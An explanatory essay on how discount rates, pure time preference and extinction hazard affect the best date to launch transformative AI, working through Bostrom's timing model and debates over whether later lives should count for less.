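# Discount rates and the case for delaying transformative AI

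## The decision to delay and the three parts of a discount rate

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which a future benefit or cost loses weight in a present decision. Economists use discount rates to judge public projects whose costs come early and whose benefits come late, such as flood walls or cuts in carbon emissions. The same arithmetic applies to transformative AI, meaning AI able to change growth, medicine and human prospects at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Delaying it would postpone any benefits, but might lower the chance that it kills everyone if researchers use the time to make it safer.

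Proposals to slow AI down are under debate in 2026. The AI Futures Project, in *AI 2040*, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, the extreme case of transformative AI, from 2030 to 2040. Axios reported in *First look* (2026) that the nonprofit's researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that he still rejects a stop or a pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project that getting the risk very low requires many years of slowdown.

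### What a delay changes

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) derives a best launch date from a simple model in which one decision-maker picks one day for the launch. He grants that real AI would arrive through many partial deployments, but a single date makes the trade-off easier to see. On launch day, everyone dies with probability P, the launch risk. Otherwise the launch succeeds, and people go on to live longer and perhaps better lives.

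Waiting gives safety researchers time to bring P down. Bostrom lets it fall at a steady proportional rate:

P(t) = p0 · e^(−st)

Here t is the wait in years, p0 is the risk of a launch today, and s is the rate of safety progress. Suppose p0 is 20 percent and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Then s is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and after five years the risk of a launch is 11.8 percent.

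Nobody knows the true value of s. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of pacing rules, Gan (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces risk. Gan's own figure is that a month of ordinary safety work removes about 8 percent of the danger of losing control of AI, but Gan fitted it to the AI Futures Project's judgments. At that rate, a year of work would remove nearly two thirds of the danger, compared with one tenth in the example here.

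People go on living during a delay, and those years count. They may be better than today's, because delaying transformative AI need not mean giving up narrower tools. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes an option that would forbid companies to improve their best models but let them sell existing ones. Under the slowdown in *AI 2040*, economic growth would still roughly double every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. People who favour delay wrote that scenario, so it deserves some caution. Bostrom expects less from narrow tools, at least in medicine, where clinical trials and slow roll-out would keep death rates from falling quickly.

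The gains from a successful launch start t years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. Someone who lives to see the later launch still receives such gains, but for each year of waiting they lose roughly the difference between a year after launch and an ordinary year now. Bostrom measures this difference with a quality ratio, k. If k is 2, a year of life after a successful launch is twice as good as a year today.

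Some people will die before a later launch. Bostrom puts deaths at about 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, and medicine after an early success might have saved many of these people. He models this with two constant death rates. Before launch, a person's yearly chance of dying, m0, is 1/40, or 2.5 percent, which matches an average of 40 remaining years. After a successful launch, it drops to m1, which he sets at 1/1,400, or about 0.07 percent, close to the rate among healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries.

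The pre-launch rate is convenient but too high for a short wait. Sixty-two million of some 8 billion people die each year, which is less than 0.8 percent, because most people are far from old age. In the model, about three times as many people therefore die during a five-year delay as current death counts imply.

The benefit of delay is a lower launch risk, which falls by 8.2 percentage points in the five-year example. The value of that reduction depends on whose lives count. A person-affecting view counts only people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose, so the loss from extinction is the loss of their lives. An impersonal view also counts the loss of every later generation. Bostrom uses the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for another paper.

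Waiting is also dangerous, because an engineered pandemic or a war could end humanity in the meantime. Gan separates the risk of building a stronger model from the risk of having a given model in the world. A pause removes only the first, so AI systems already in use keep adding risk every month it lasts.

### Present value and the discount factor

Some of these gains and losses fall next year and others centuries from now. Present value puts them on one scale: it is what a future benefit or loss is worth today after discounting. To find it, one multiplies the future amount by a discount factor, which at a yearly rate r and a distance of t years is 1/(1 + r)^t. For 100 units of some benefit the results are these:

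| Discount rate | Present value of 100 units in 10 years | Present value of 100 units in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 90.5 | 37.0 |
| 3 percent | 74.4 | 5.2 |
| 7 percent | 50.8 | 0.1 |

Official rates for ordinary public projects mostly lie in this range. The choice between 1 and 7 percent changes the present value of a benefit ten years away by a factor of less than two, and that of a benefit a hundred years away by a factor of about 320. Both horizons matter for AI, because the wait might last two years or ten, while the benefits of a successful launch and the losses from a failed one stretch over centuries.

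Models of launch timing mostly use a continuous version of the discount factor, e^(−rt). It gives nearly the same results (100 units in ten years at 3 percent are worth 74.1 today instead of 74.4) and makes the algebra easier because separate rates add. In this version, a benefit of one unit a year for ever has a present value of 1/r, which is 100 units at 1 percent, 33 at 3 percent and 14 at 7 percent.

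### The Ramsey rule and the hazard rate

Two people can both discount at 3 percent and agree on nothing else, because the figure can rest on quite different beliefs. The usual way to take it apart goes back to Frank Ramsey, who in 1928 asked how much a society should save. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, note that the rule now known by his name does not appear in his paper, though it expresses the attitude to saving that he set out there:

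consumption discount rate = ρ + ηg

The first term, ρ, is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. With a ρ of 1 percent, a happy year a century from now counts for a little over a third of an equally happy year today, even if the people are just as numerous, just as rich and certain to exist.

The product ηg is the part of the discount rate that accounts for rising wealth. Growth, g, is the yearly rise in consumption per person, and the curvature of utility, η, is how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much good from an extra dollar, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. With growth of 2 percent and an η of 1.5, ηg is 3 percent a year. This discount is justified only if later people do turn out richer, because it reflects their smaller need for the extra dollar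 rather than indifference to them.

To these one can add a hazard rate, λ, for the chance that nobody is left. A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given period if it has not happened yet. In Gan's example, a catastrophe hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly lower than the sum because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet. Below, λ is yearly and covers extinction from causes other than the AI launch.

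Multiplying the three weights shows why the rates add. An extra unit of consumption in year t gets a weight of e^(−ρt) for its date. By then consumption per person has grown by a factor of e^(gt), which scales the value of an extra unit by e^(−ηgt). Humanity survives to year t with probability e^(−λt). The product is e^(−(ρ + ηg + λ)t). If ρ is 1 percent, η is 1.5, g is 2 percent and λ is 0.1 percent, the full rate is 4.1 percent a year. The derivation assumes a change too small to affect growth or survival, which may not hold for transformative AI.

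Growth and the hazard rate are forecasts, so better evidence could show that an estimate of either is wrong. Pure time preference (ρ) is a moral judgment when it guides public policy, and Ramsey called discounting on that basis "ethically indefensible". Some economists instead estimate ρ from how people save and borrow. This makes ρ an empirical matter, but whether a government should follow those people's preferences is still a moral question.

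Curvature, or η, is harder to classify as an empirical matter or a value. Beard and Kaczmarek regard it as something researchers can measure, namely how much good an extra unit of consumption does at different levels of income. The climate economist William Nordhaus used it to express aversion to inequality between generations, which is a value. His critics Nicholas Stern and Chris Taylor replied that anyone who picks a high η to discount the future should also favour very large redistribution today. If η is 3 and a rich person has five times the resources of a poor one, an extra dollar does 5³ = 125 times as much good for the poor person, so a transfer would be worth making even if over 99 percent of the money were lost on the way.

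Authors label these parts differently, which causes confusion. Stern's review of climate policy assumed a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year and made it the only component of what Beard and Kaczmarek call pure time preference. In the terms used here, Stern's ρ is zero and his λ is 0.1 percent. An annual risk of 0.1 percent adds up to a 9.5 percent chance of extinction over a century.

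### Why money, lives and survival need different rates

Suppose a government adds up the parts, gets 4.1 percent, and applies that rate to everything. The rate may be about right for money. An extra dollar in fifty years goes to people who are richer than people are now and who may not be there to spend it, so every part of the rate applies and the dollar is worth 13 cents today.

The argument about extra dollars doesn't imply that a year of healthy life is worth less to someone who is richer. Bostrom cites work by Robert Hall and Charles Jones arguing that as societies get richer, extra consumption matters less and less while extra years of life keep their value, so people spend a growing share of income on health. The ηg part therefore drops out of the discount rate for years of life, leaving ρ + λ, or 1.1 percent. At that rate, a year of healthy life fifty years from now counts for 0.58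 of a year today, or 0.95 if ρ is zero. At the government's single rate, it would count for 0.13.

Extinction eliminates all later benefits, so survival can't be valued like a benefit that arrives on a particular date. Cutting launch risk by one percentage point is worth one percent of the present value of everything that would follow a successful launch. A lower discount rate increases that present value, which for a constant stream of benefits is seven times as large at 1 percent as at 7 percent.

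An analyst can also count the same risk twice. Beard and Kaczmarek restrict the hazard in a discount rate to background risk, the part that does not depend on the choice being made. Launch risk depends on that choice, so P enters the calculation directly, as a probability of losing everything. Someone who also raised the discount rate because AI might kill everyone would count those deaths twice. Similarly, people often want good things early because they might die before later ones arrive, but Bostrom leaves that motive out of ρ because m0 and m1 already account for it.

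Individual mortality and extinction each give a person a reason to be impatient, but they need separate symbols. According to *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of extinction risk and discounting, people who care about others can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but they can't hedge against extinction this way.

| Symbol | Quantity | Kind of claim | Other notation |
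|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | Pure time preference | Moral judgment | δ in Beard and Kaczmarek |
| η | Curvature of utility | Partly measurable, partly moral | γ in Bostrom, for life-years instead of consumption |
| g | Growth rate of consumption per person | Forecast | |
| λ | Hazard rate: yearly chance of extinction from causes other than the AI launch, given survival so far | Forecast | Part of δ in Beard and Kaczmarek |
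| m0, m1 | A person's yearly chance of dying before and after a successful launch | Forecast | |
| P, p0 | Launch risk, and its value for a launch today | Forecast | P_doom in Bostrom, for P |
| s | Safety progress: continuous yearly rate at which waiting lowers launch risk | Forecast | r in Bostrom |
| k | Quality ratio: how good a year is after a successful launch, divided by how good a year is now | Partly forecast, partly moral | q1/q0 in Bostrom |

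## How pure time preference moves the best launch date

In Bostrom's timing model, a higher rate of pure time preference (ρ) often favors a longer delay, even though it normally counts against waiting by making later benefits worth less. A higher ρ always lengthens the best delay if a year of life is equally good before and after the launch, but shortens it if life after the launch is sufficiently better. Bostrom describes this reversal in words and does not say exactly where it happens, but the turning point follows from his formulas and depends on how fast safety research progresses.

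### The test for one more year of waiting

Bostrom counts the years that a person alive today can expect to live, with less weight on later years if ρ is above zero. A year before the launch counts as one and a year after a successful launch as k. Anyone who reaches a successful launch can then look forward to a life with the following present value, measured on launch day:

W = k / (m1 + ρ)

The prize, W, is 1,400 years when m1 is 1/1,400, k is 1 and there is no discounting. Raising ρ to 3 percent reduces it to 32.6 years, because years in the far future then count for almost nothing.

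A plan to launch after t years has an expected value of

V(t) = [1 − e^(−(m0 + ρ)t)] / (m0 + ρ) + e^(−(m0 + ρ)t) · (1 − P(t)) · W

The part before the plus sign is the value of the years lived while waiting. The rest is the value of the prize, reduced because the person may die before the launch (m0 is 1/40 a year), a later prize counts for less, and the launch may kill everyone.

To see whether a little more waiting helps, one differentiates V(t) and checks the sign. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

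1 + s · P · W > (m0 + ρ) · (1 − P) · W

The 1 on the left is the year lived now. The other term on the left is the safety gained. Research lowers launch risk at a rate of s · P a year, and each percentage point is worth one percent of the prize. The right side is the loss from waiting. The expected prize is (1 − P) · W, and it shrinks at a rate of m0 + ρ a year, because some people die before collecting it and the others care less about it the later it comes.

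As launch risk falls, the left side shrinks and the right side grows, so at some point waiting stops being worthwhile. If k is 1, that point comes after

t* = (1/s) · ln[ p0(m0 + ρ + s) / (m0 − m1) ]

years. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The same rule is easier to read as a threshold. The time to launch is when launch risk has dropped to

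(m0 − m1) / (m0 + ρ + s)

Here ρ appears only in the denominator, so a more impatient person waits until the launch risk is lower, which takes longer to achieve through research.

The threshold does not depend on the date, so if ρ is constant, someone who solves the problem again after waiting a year will choose the same launch day as before. If ρ is higher for the near future than for the distant future, the same person might keep postponing the launch.

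### A launch risk of 20 percent

Bostrom tries values for ρ of 1.5, 3 and 5 percent, which he calls low, medium and high. The table shows the test for a launch today at each of these values and in the undiscounted case, with k = 1. It uses the earlier example, in which a launch risk of 20 percent falls by a tenth each year. Gains and losses are in years of present-day life per year of waiting.

| ρ | Prize (W) | Year lived now | Safety gained | Prize lost | Best delay | Risk at launch |
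|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,400 | 1 | 29.5 | 28.0 | 0.7 years | 18.6% |
| 1.5% | 63.6 | 1 | 1.34 | 2.04 | 1.7 years | 16.7% |
| 3% | 32.6 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.43 | 2.6 years | 15.1% |
| 5% | 19.7 | 1 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 3.8 years | 13.5% |

Without discounting, the safety gained from a short wait is worth 29.5 years and the prize lost is worth 28, so safety alone justifies the wait and the year lived now hardly matters. At a 3 percent discount rate, the safety gained is worth less than half the prize lost. Waiting is still better, because the year lived now keeps its full value while discounting shrinks both the safety gained and the prize lost.

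The prize shrinks so much because most of it is far away. Of the 1,400 years, 93 percent come more than a century after the launch. At a ρ of 3 percent, those years make up less than 5 percent of the discounted prize. When k is 1, launching today doesn't improve the coming year. It risks that year in exchange for extra years much later, which an impatient person values little.

Missing the best launch date by a year or two loses little expected value here, so the difference between a best delay of 1.7 years and one of 2.6 years matters little. Launching today instead of on the best date loses 0.07 percent of the expected value with no discounting, 1.2 percent at a ρ of 3 percent, and 2.3 percent at 5 percent.

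Impatience has a larger effect when safety research is slow. If launch risk is 80 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, Bostrom's best delay is 14.3 years without discounting, and 49.7, 75.8 and 102.5 years at his three discount rates. (His undiscounted table also gives 14.3 years for a risk of 95 percent at the same pace, which looks like a slip, since his formula gives 31.4.) His model counts only people alive today. At the death rate he assumes, 15 percent of them would survive a wait of 75.8 years, so a delay that long is close to a decision never to launch.

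When safety research is fast, ρ hardly matters. If a launch risk of 20 percent halves every year, the best delay is 2.6 years with no discounting and 2.7 years at 5 percent. This is because the threshold contains the sum of s and ρ, and adding 0.05 to an s of 0.69 changes that sum little. When s is only 0.01, the same addition changes it a great deal, and the factor 1/s in the formula for t* then multiplies the effect by a hundred.

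If research achieves nothing at all, the only choice is between launching now and never launching. For this case Bostrom finds that a launch raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below 97 percent, a figure that assumes no discounting. With discounting, the limit for k = 1 is

1 − (m1 + ρ) / (m0 + ρ)

which comes to 61 percent at a ρ of 1.5 percent, 44 percent at 3 percent and 32 percent at 5 percent. The willingness to accept a near-certain catastrophe for the sake of a very long life therefore depends on being almost perfectly patient.

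### When life after the launch is better

People who want transformative AI soon mostly expect it to make life better as well as longer, which means a k above 1. In his Appendix C Bostrom derives a launch threshold for any k, which in the notation used here is

[m0 + ρ − (m1 + ρ)/k] / (m0 + ρ + s)

If k is 1, the two ρ's in the numerator cancel and the formula reduces to the earlier threshold. If k is above 1, they don't cancel, and a higher ρ raises both the numerator and the denominator, so greater impatience can raise or lower the threshold.

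Which way it goes follows from differentiating the threshold with respect to ρ. The result is positive, meaning that a more impatient person accepts a higher launch risk and so launches sooner, when s(k − 1) is greater than m0 − m1. Rearranged, discounting hastens the launch if

k > 1 + (m0 − m1)/s

Bostrom does not state this condition, but it follows from his formula. The condition does not contain ρ, so for given death rates and a given pace of safety research, raising ρ from 0% to 1% moves the best launch date in the same direction as raising it from 4% to 5%.

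Impatience gives the coming year more weight relative to later years, so it favours whichever choice makes that year better. Waiting gives one ordinary year, while launching gives a year worth k if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, for an average of (1 − P) · k, where P is the launch risk. If P is 20 percent and k is 1, launching gives 0.8 of an ordinary year on average, so impatience favours waiting. If k is 2, the average rises to 1.6, and an impatient person has a strong reason to hurry.

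In the worked case, impatience favours an earlier launch once k exceeds about 1.23, which requires life after the launch to be only about a quarter better than life now. If safety improves by 1 percent a year, the threshold is about 3.4, and at a tenth of a percent a year it is about 25. Slow research raises the threshold because a patient person then has little reason to wait and would launch even at a high risk. At that risk, launching makes the coming year look bad unless k is large.

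When k is 2, the best delay in the worked case is about half a year with no discounting and zero at a ρ of 1.5 percent or more. The table compares this with harder cases, with all delays in years. Most of the figures are from Bostrom, and the rest follow from his formula.

| Launch risk today | Yearly fall in risk | k | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
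| 20% | 10% | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 10% | 1 | 13.8 | 14.9 | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 13.7 | 12.2 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| 80% | 1% | 1 | 14.3 | 49.7 | 75.8 | 102.5 |
| 80% | 1% | 2 | 12.9 | 21.9 | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| 80% | 1% | 10 | 11.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

A k of 2 is above 1.23 but below 3.4. Discounting therefore shortens the delay when risk falls by 10 percent a year and lengthens it when risk falls by 1 percent. In the last row, where k is 10, raising ρ from zero to 5 percent cuts the best delay from nearly twelve years to none, even though the launch has an 80 percent chance of killing everyone.

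Better life after the launch raises the risk threshold much more for impatient people than for patient ones. As k grows without limit, the threshold approaches (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + s), and above that level of risk waiting is better no matter how good life after the launch would be. In the worked case with no discounting, this ceiling is 19.2 percent, compared with a threshold of 18.6 percent when k is 1. A patient person already has 1,400 years to gain, so making those years better barely changes the risk they would accept. At a ρ of 3 percent, the threshold is 15.1 percent when k is 1 and can rise to 34.3 percent.

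### Risk aversion over years of life

The formulas so far treat a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40. Few people would agree. Most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and Bostrom allows for this by applying a utility function to x, the total of a person's discounted years:

u(x) = x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

The larger γ is, the less an extra year adds to the value of an already long life. Bostrom takes his middle value of 0.26 from research on how people value length of life. At that value, a life twice as long is 67 percent better.

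Risk aversion makes people more cautious about the launch. In Bostrom's worked case, with a launch risk of 20 percent, a k of 2 and a ρ of 3 percent, a γ of 0.26 lengthens the best delay from zero to 1.1 years. The delay is 1.8 months if γ is 0.15, the low end of his range, and 1.9 years if it is 0.35, the high end. When launch risk is 80 percent, a γ of 0.26 lengthens the delay from 11.1 to 12.5 years. The effect also depends on the form of the utility function. With an exponential function, which Bostrom calibrates to the same risk aversion, launching at once is again best in the 20 percent case.

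Bostrom also applies the curvature unevenly. He treats a failed launch as a separate outcome with its own utility, but he averages deaths from ordinary causes into x before calculating utility. At the start of the wait, an ordinary death therefore counts only 1 − γ, or 74 percent, as much as a death in a failed launch. Someone averse to losing their future years should mind both equally. A rough calculation that treats the two alike cuts the best delay from 1.1 years to about four months, so risk aversion still favours some caution, but less than in his tables.

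### Safety progress that comes in a burst

A constant s simplifies the algebra but is unlikely to be true. Before anyone has built transformative AI, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and on theory. Once it exists, they can test it directly and perhaps use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that stage, which then fades as researchers solve the easier problems.

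In his illustrative numbers, launch risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after the system is ready, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for the five years after that, and 2 percent a year from then on. These rates are guesses, but the pattern of slowing progress matters more than the exact figures. With a k of 2, a ρ of 3 percent, a γ of 0.26 and a system that is ready today, the best pause is 1.3 years if launch risk starts at 20 percent and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent. Both pauses end when progress slows, because the slower pace often means that waiting longer is no longer worthwhile.

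With progress of this kind, the discount rate can stop affecting the best launch date. In the 20 percent case with a k of 1 and no risk aversion, launch risk falls to about 10.5 percent after 1.3 years. While progress runs at 25 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile at any risk above about 7 or 8 percent. Once progress drops to 5 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile only above a threshold of at least 19 percent. At every ρ from zero to 5 percent, 10.5 percent lies between the two thresholds, so the best pause is always 1.3 years. With a constant s, the best delay ranged from 0.7 to 3.8 years.

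The burst also affects how quickly the system should be developed. Suppose it is five years away, launch risk is 20 percent and falls by 5 percent a year until then, and the decision-maker can speed up development. Bostrom finds it best to get the system ready at once, pause for 1.3 years, and then launch, 3.7 years earlier than planned. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The calculation assumes that hurrying sacrifices only the safety research that would have happened in the skipped years. If a rushed system were also more dangerous or harder to study, the case for hurrying would be weaker.

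In a further version, the decision-maker does not know the launch risk and learns about it from tests. The initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 percent, and the system's chance of failing a given test equals its launch risk at the time. The best launch date then depends on the test results. Testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years if safety research slows to 5 percent a year in the third stage. If research continues at 10 percent, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because good results allow an earlier launch.

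### Which assumptions carry the result

The table shows the best delay in years under Bostrom's test, starting from the worked case with a launch risk of 20 percent and changing one assumption at a time. Unless a row states otherwise, k is 1, launch risk falls by 10 percent a year and there is no risk aversion.

| Assumption | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's inputs | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
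| 0.8% of people die each year before the launch | 10.8 | 12.0 | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| The same, with k = 2 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Life expectancy after the launch is 60 more years | 10.8 | 11.9 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| Death rates fall five years after the launch | 0.7 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Launch risk falls 8.3% a month | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The best delay is most sensitive to the death rate before the launch. Bostrom assumes 2.5 percent a year, about three times the present rate. Whether to wait another year depends on how many people would die during that year, so the present rate is the right one for a short delay. Using it raises the best delay without discounting from eight months to almost eleven years. The death rate of people alive today would rise as they aged during such a wait, but even at 1 percent a year the best delay is 8.6 years. Medical advances before the launch would lengthen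 it further.

The gain from waiting also increases. At the lower death rate and with no discounting, launching on the best date is worth 8 percent more than launching today, compared with 0.07 percent more on Bostrom's inputs.

The lower death rate also makes pure time preference matter far more if life after the launch is twice as good. The best delay is then ten years with no discounting, five years at 1.5 percent and a few days at 5 percent. With fewer deaths to avoid, waiting does harm mainly by postponing better years, and how much that matters depends on ρ. The turning point for k also falls, from 1.23 to 1.07. On realistic death rates, pure time preference is therefore mostly a reason to launch sooner, and a strong one, for anyone who expects life after a successful launch to be clearly better.

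Bostrom's delays are short only if AI extends life by a great deal, but the exact figure of 1,400 years matters little. Without discounting, the best delay is 0.7 years at that figure and would be 0.4 years if nobody ever died after a successful launch. If AI raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the delay would be 10.8 years. Bostrom also assumes that death rates fall on launch day, whereas even Amodei allows five to ten years for the main cures. A five-year lag makes no visible difference to the best delay for a patient person, but at a ρ of 3 percent it lengthens that delay from 2.6 to 4.2 years.

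The pace of safety research is the least certain input. The last row of the table uses the monthly figure from Gan, who chose it so that a twelve-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan's catastrophe is a loss of control over AI, with the risk spread across many months of development, so it is only loosely comparable to Bostrom's launch risk. If research is that productive, the best delay is about two years at any of these discount rates. If it is half as productive, the best delay is about three years, and ρ again hardly changes it. Pure time preference matters most for people who expect safety research to be slow, or who think life after the launch will be much better than life now.

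The calculations behind all of these delays include only people alive today. The mathematician Haggstrom objects to that restriction in *Full speed ahead!*, and also to the failure to consider whether those people would consent to the gamble.

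## Whether later lives should count for less

In Bostrom's model, waiting does harm mainly because people alive today die before the launch. Those deaths matter less to total welfare once later generations count too, because children replace the dead and humanity goes on. The harm from a delay then depends on the yearly rate at which future welfare is discounted, which is pure time preference (ρ) plus the hazard rate (λ).

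### The price of a year

Suppose a successful launch opens a long and much better future, and a delay moves all of it back without changing it otherwise. A delay of t years multiplies its present value by e^(−(ρ + λ)t), so each year costs a share of about ρ + λ. Safety research can make up for this by raising the chance that the future happens at all. If survival is already likely, one more percentage point adds about 1 percent to the expected value, which pays for

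0.01 / (ρ + λ)

years of delay. That is 10 years at a combined rate of 0.1 percent, one year at 1 percent and four months at 3 percent.

Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point justifies a longer delay when survival is unlikely. Going from a 20 to a 21 percent chance raises the expected value by a twentieth, which is enough to offset about 49 years of delay at an annual discount rate of 0.1 percent, or almost five years at 1 percent.

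The formula overstates the loss from waiting if life before the launch is also worth a good deal. With a launch risk of 20 percent, the loss from a year of delay is only three eighths of the share given above if the quality ratio (k) is 2, and seven eighths if k is 10.

The best launch date follows from Bostrom's threshold if λ replaces both death rates, which assumes that the launch leaves the hazard from other causes unchanged. For humanity as a whole, the time to launch is when launch risk has fallen to

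(1 − 1/k) · (ρ + λ) / (ρ + λ + s)

If k is 1, the threshold is zero, so a launch that only let existing people live longer, in place of new people with equally good lives, would not justify any risk. If k is above 1, a higher ρ always raises the threshold and brings the launch forward. In Bostrom's model, impatience can lengthen the best delay only because a successful launch makes individual lives longer.

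The table assumes a launch risk of 20 percent today and a k so large that the years spent waiting hardly count. Its second column assumes that survival is already likely.

| ρ + λ per year | Delay that one point pays for | Best delay if risk falls 10% a year | Best delay if risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001% | 10 million years | 160 years | 1,400 years |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 29 years | 79 years |
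| 1% | 1 year | 8 years | none |
| 3% | 4 months | none | none |

Even at the lowest discount rate, the best delay is far shorter than 10 million years. After 160 years of steady progress, launch risk would be about one in 100 million, and more research could hardly reduce it further. The quality ratio, k, matters at the higher rates. At 3 percent, with risk falling by 10 percent a year, a k of 2 lengthens the best delay from zero to 5.6 years.

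### Bostrom's argument of 2003

The first row of the table matches an argument Bostrom published in 2003. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) calls this argument the intellectual foundation for giving extinction risk extraordinary moral weight.

Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support 10²³ people. Each second of delay in settling it would then mean more than ten trillion fewer potential lives. Even so, he concluded that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years to raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a one-year delay loses at most about a billionth of what the future could hold, while the extra percentage point is worth a hundredth of it.

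The conclusion requires that value adds up across lives, that those lives are worth living and that welfare loses almost no weight with time. Setting ρ to zero is not enough, because if the hazard rate stayed at 0.1 percent a year forever, humanity could expect to last only another 1,000 years, and a one-point reduction in risk would justify a delay of only ten years. The argument therefore also depends on civilization becoming almost perfectly safe once it has survived the launch.

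The case for delay also depends on extinction destroying nearly all of the future's value. Barnett disputes this for extinction caused by AI. An asteroid would leave a lifeless planet, but AI systems that killed everyone would probably build a civilization and might settle other galaxies. Barnett regards that outcome as a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but not as an astronomical loss.

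How much this objection matters depends on the discount rate. Without discounting, it matters only if it is almost completely right. Even if an AI civilization were worth 99 percent as much as a human one, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would still justify a delay of 100,000 years. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, an AI civilization worth half as much as a human one would reduce the delay justified by the same gain from a year to six months.

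### Arguments against pure time preference

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, blamed the discounting of later enjoyments on "the weakness of the imagination". He still worked out its implications, using a rate that halves the weight of welfare every century. At that rate, about 0.7 percent a year, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival offsets 17 months of delay.

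His argument does not quite extend to extinction because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* explains, he took the number of future people as given. Bostrom's 2003 argument depends on two separate claims, that people born in 2200 matter as much as people born today and that it would be a loss if nobody were born in 2200.

The philosopher Derek Parfit, later joined by the economist Tyler Cowen, argued that people who discount for time are really doing so for other reasons, such as that later benefits may be less certain or may go to richer people. Each of these reasons should be counted separately, because none of them grows at a steady rate over time. Beard and Kaczmarek give one of Parfit's examples, in which some future people will be poor even if most are rich, and it would be wrong to count the poor for less because they were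 born at the same time as the rich.

Applied to AI, this argument removes pure time preference (ρ) from the discount rate and leaves the extinction hazard (λ). Stern takes this position and puts the hazard at 0.1 percent a year. At that rate, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival offsets ten years of delay.

A constant rate looks even worse when applied to the past. At 1 percent a year, someone living 10,000 years ago would have been right to give up the existence of everyone alive today for one extra second of one person's life. At 0.1 percent, today's eight billion people would have counted for as much as 360,000 people then, so the trade would have been a terrible mistake. This is a strong argument against using rates of 1 percent or more for a future as long as the one AI might make possible, but a much weaker argument against rates near Stern's.

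### Arguments for pure time preference

Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, say that economists choose discount rates mainly from market prices or from ethical principles. Nordhaus used market prices. Part of the case for this is the democratic argument that a government acting for its citizens should respect how they weigh the present against the future, even if philosophers disagree.

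But interest rates reflect ηg as well as ρ, so they do not give ρ directly. If the interest rate is 5 percent and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, ρ is 2 percent when η is 1.5 and 1 percent when η is 2. Each percentage point added to the probability of survival would then justify a delay of up to six months in the first case and up to a year in the second.

Market rates have a more basic limitation when the decision concerns extinction. They reflect how savers and borrowers spread their own spending over their lives, and perhaps how much they want to leave to their children, but not how bad they think it would be if there were no later generations. Market rates are therefore better evidence for Bostrom's model, in which existing people weigh their own later years, than for a calculation over the whole human future.

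Another argument for a positive ρ is that a zero rate demands too much saving. Under Ramsey's rule, which assumes a zero rate, a nation should save until the amount saved, multiplied by the value of an extra pound of spending, equals the gap between its present enjoyment and the greatest it could ever reach. In his illustration, a family with £500 a year should save £300. He admitted this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

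Kenneth Arrow made the objection more general. He imagined an investment that only the first generation can make and that pays a small return to every later generation forever. Without discounting, the endless gains outweigh almost any sacrifice, which Arrow called "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". Tjalling Koopmans had found in the 1960s that some growth models without discounting have no best savings plan, because postponing consumption a little longer is always better.

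Delaying AI has the same structure as Arrow's example. By Bostrom's 2003 figures, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. That reduction would save an average of eight people alive today, while the delay might lead to up to 62 million deaths, the number that occur each year.

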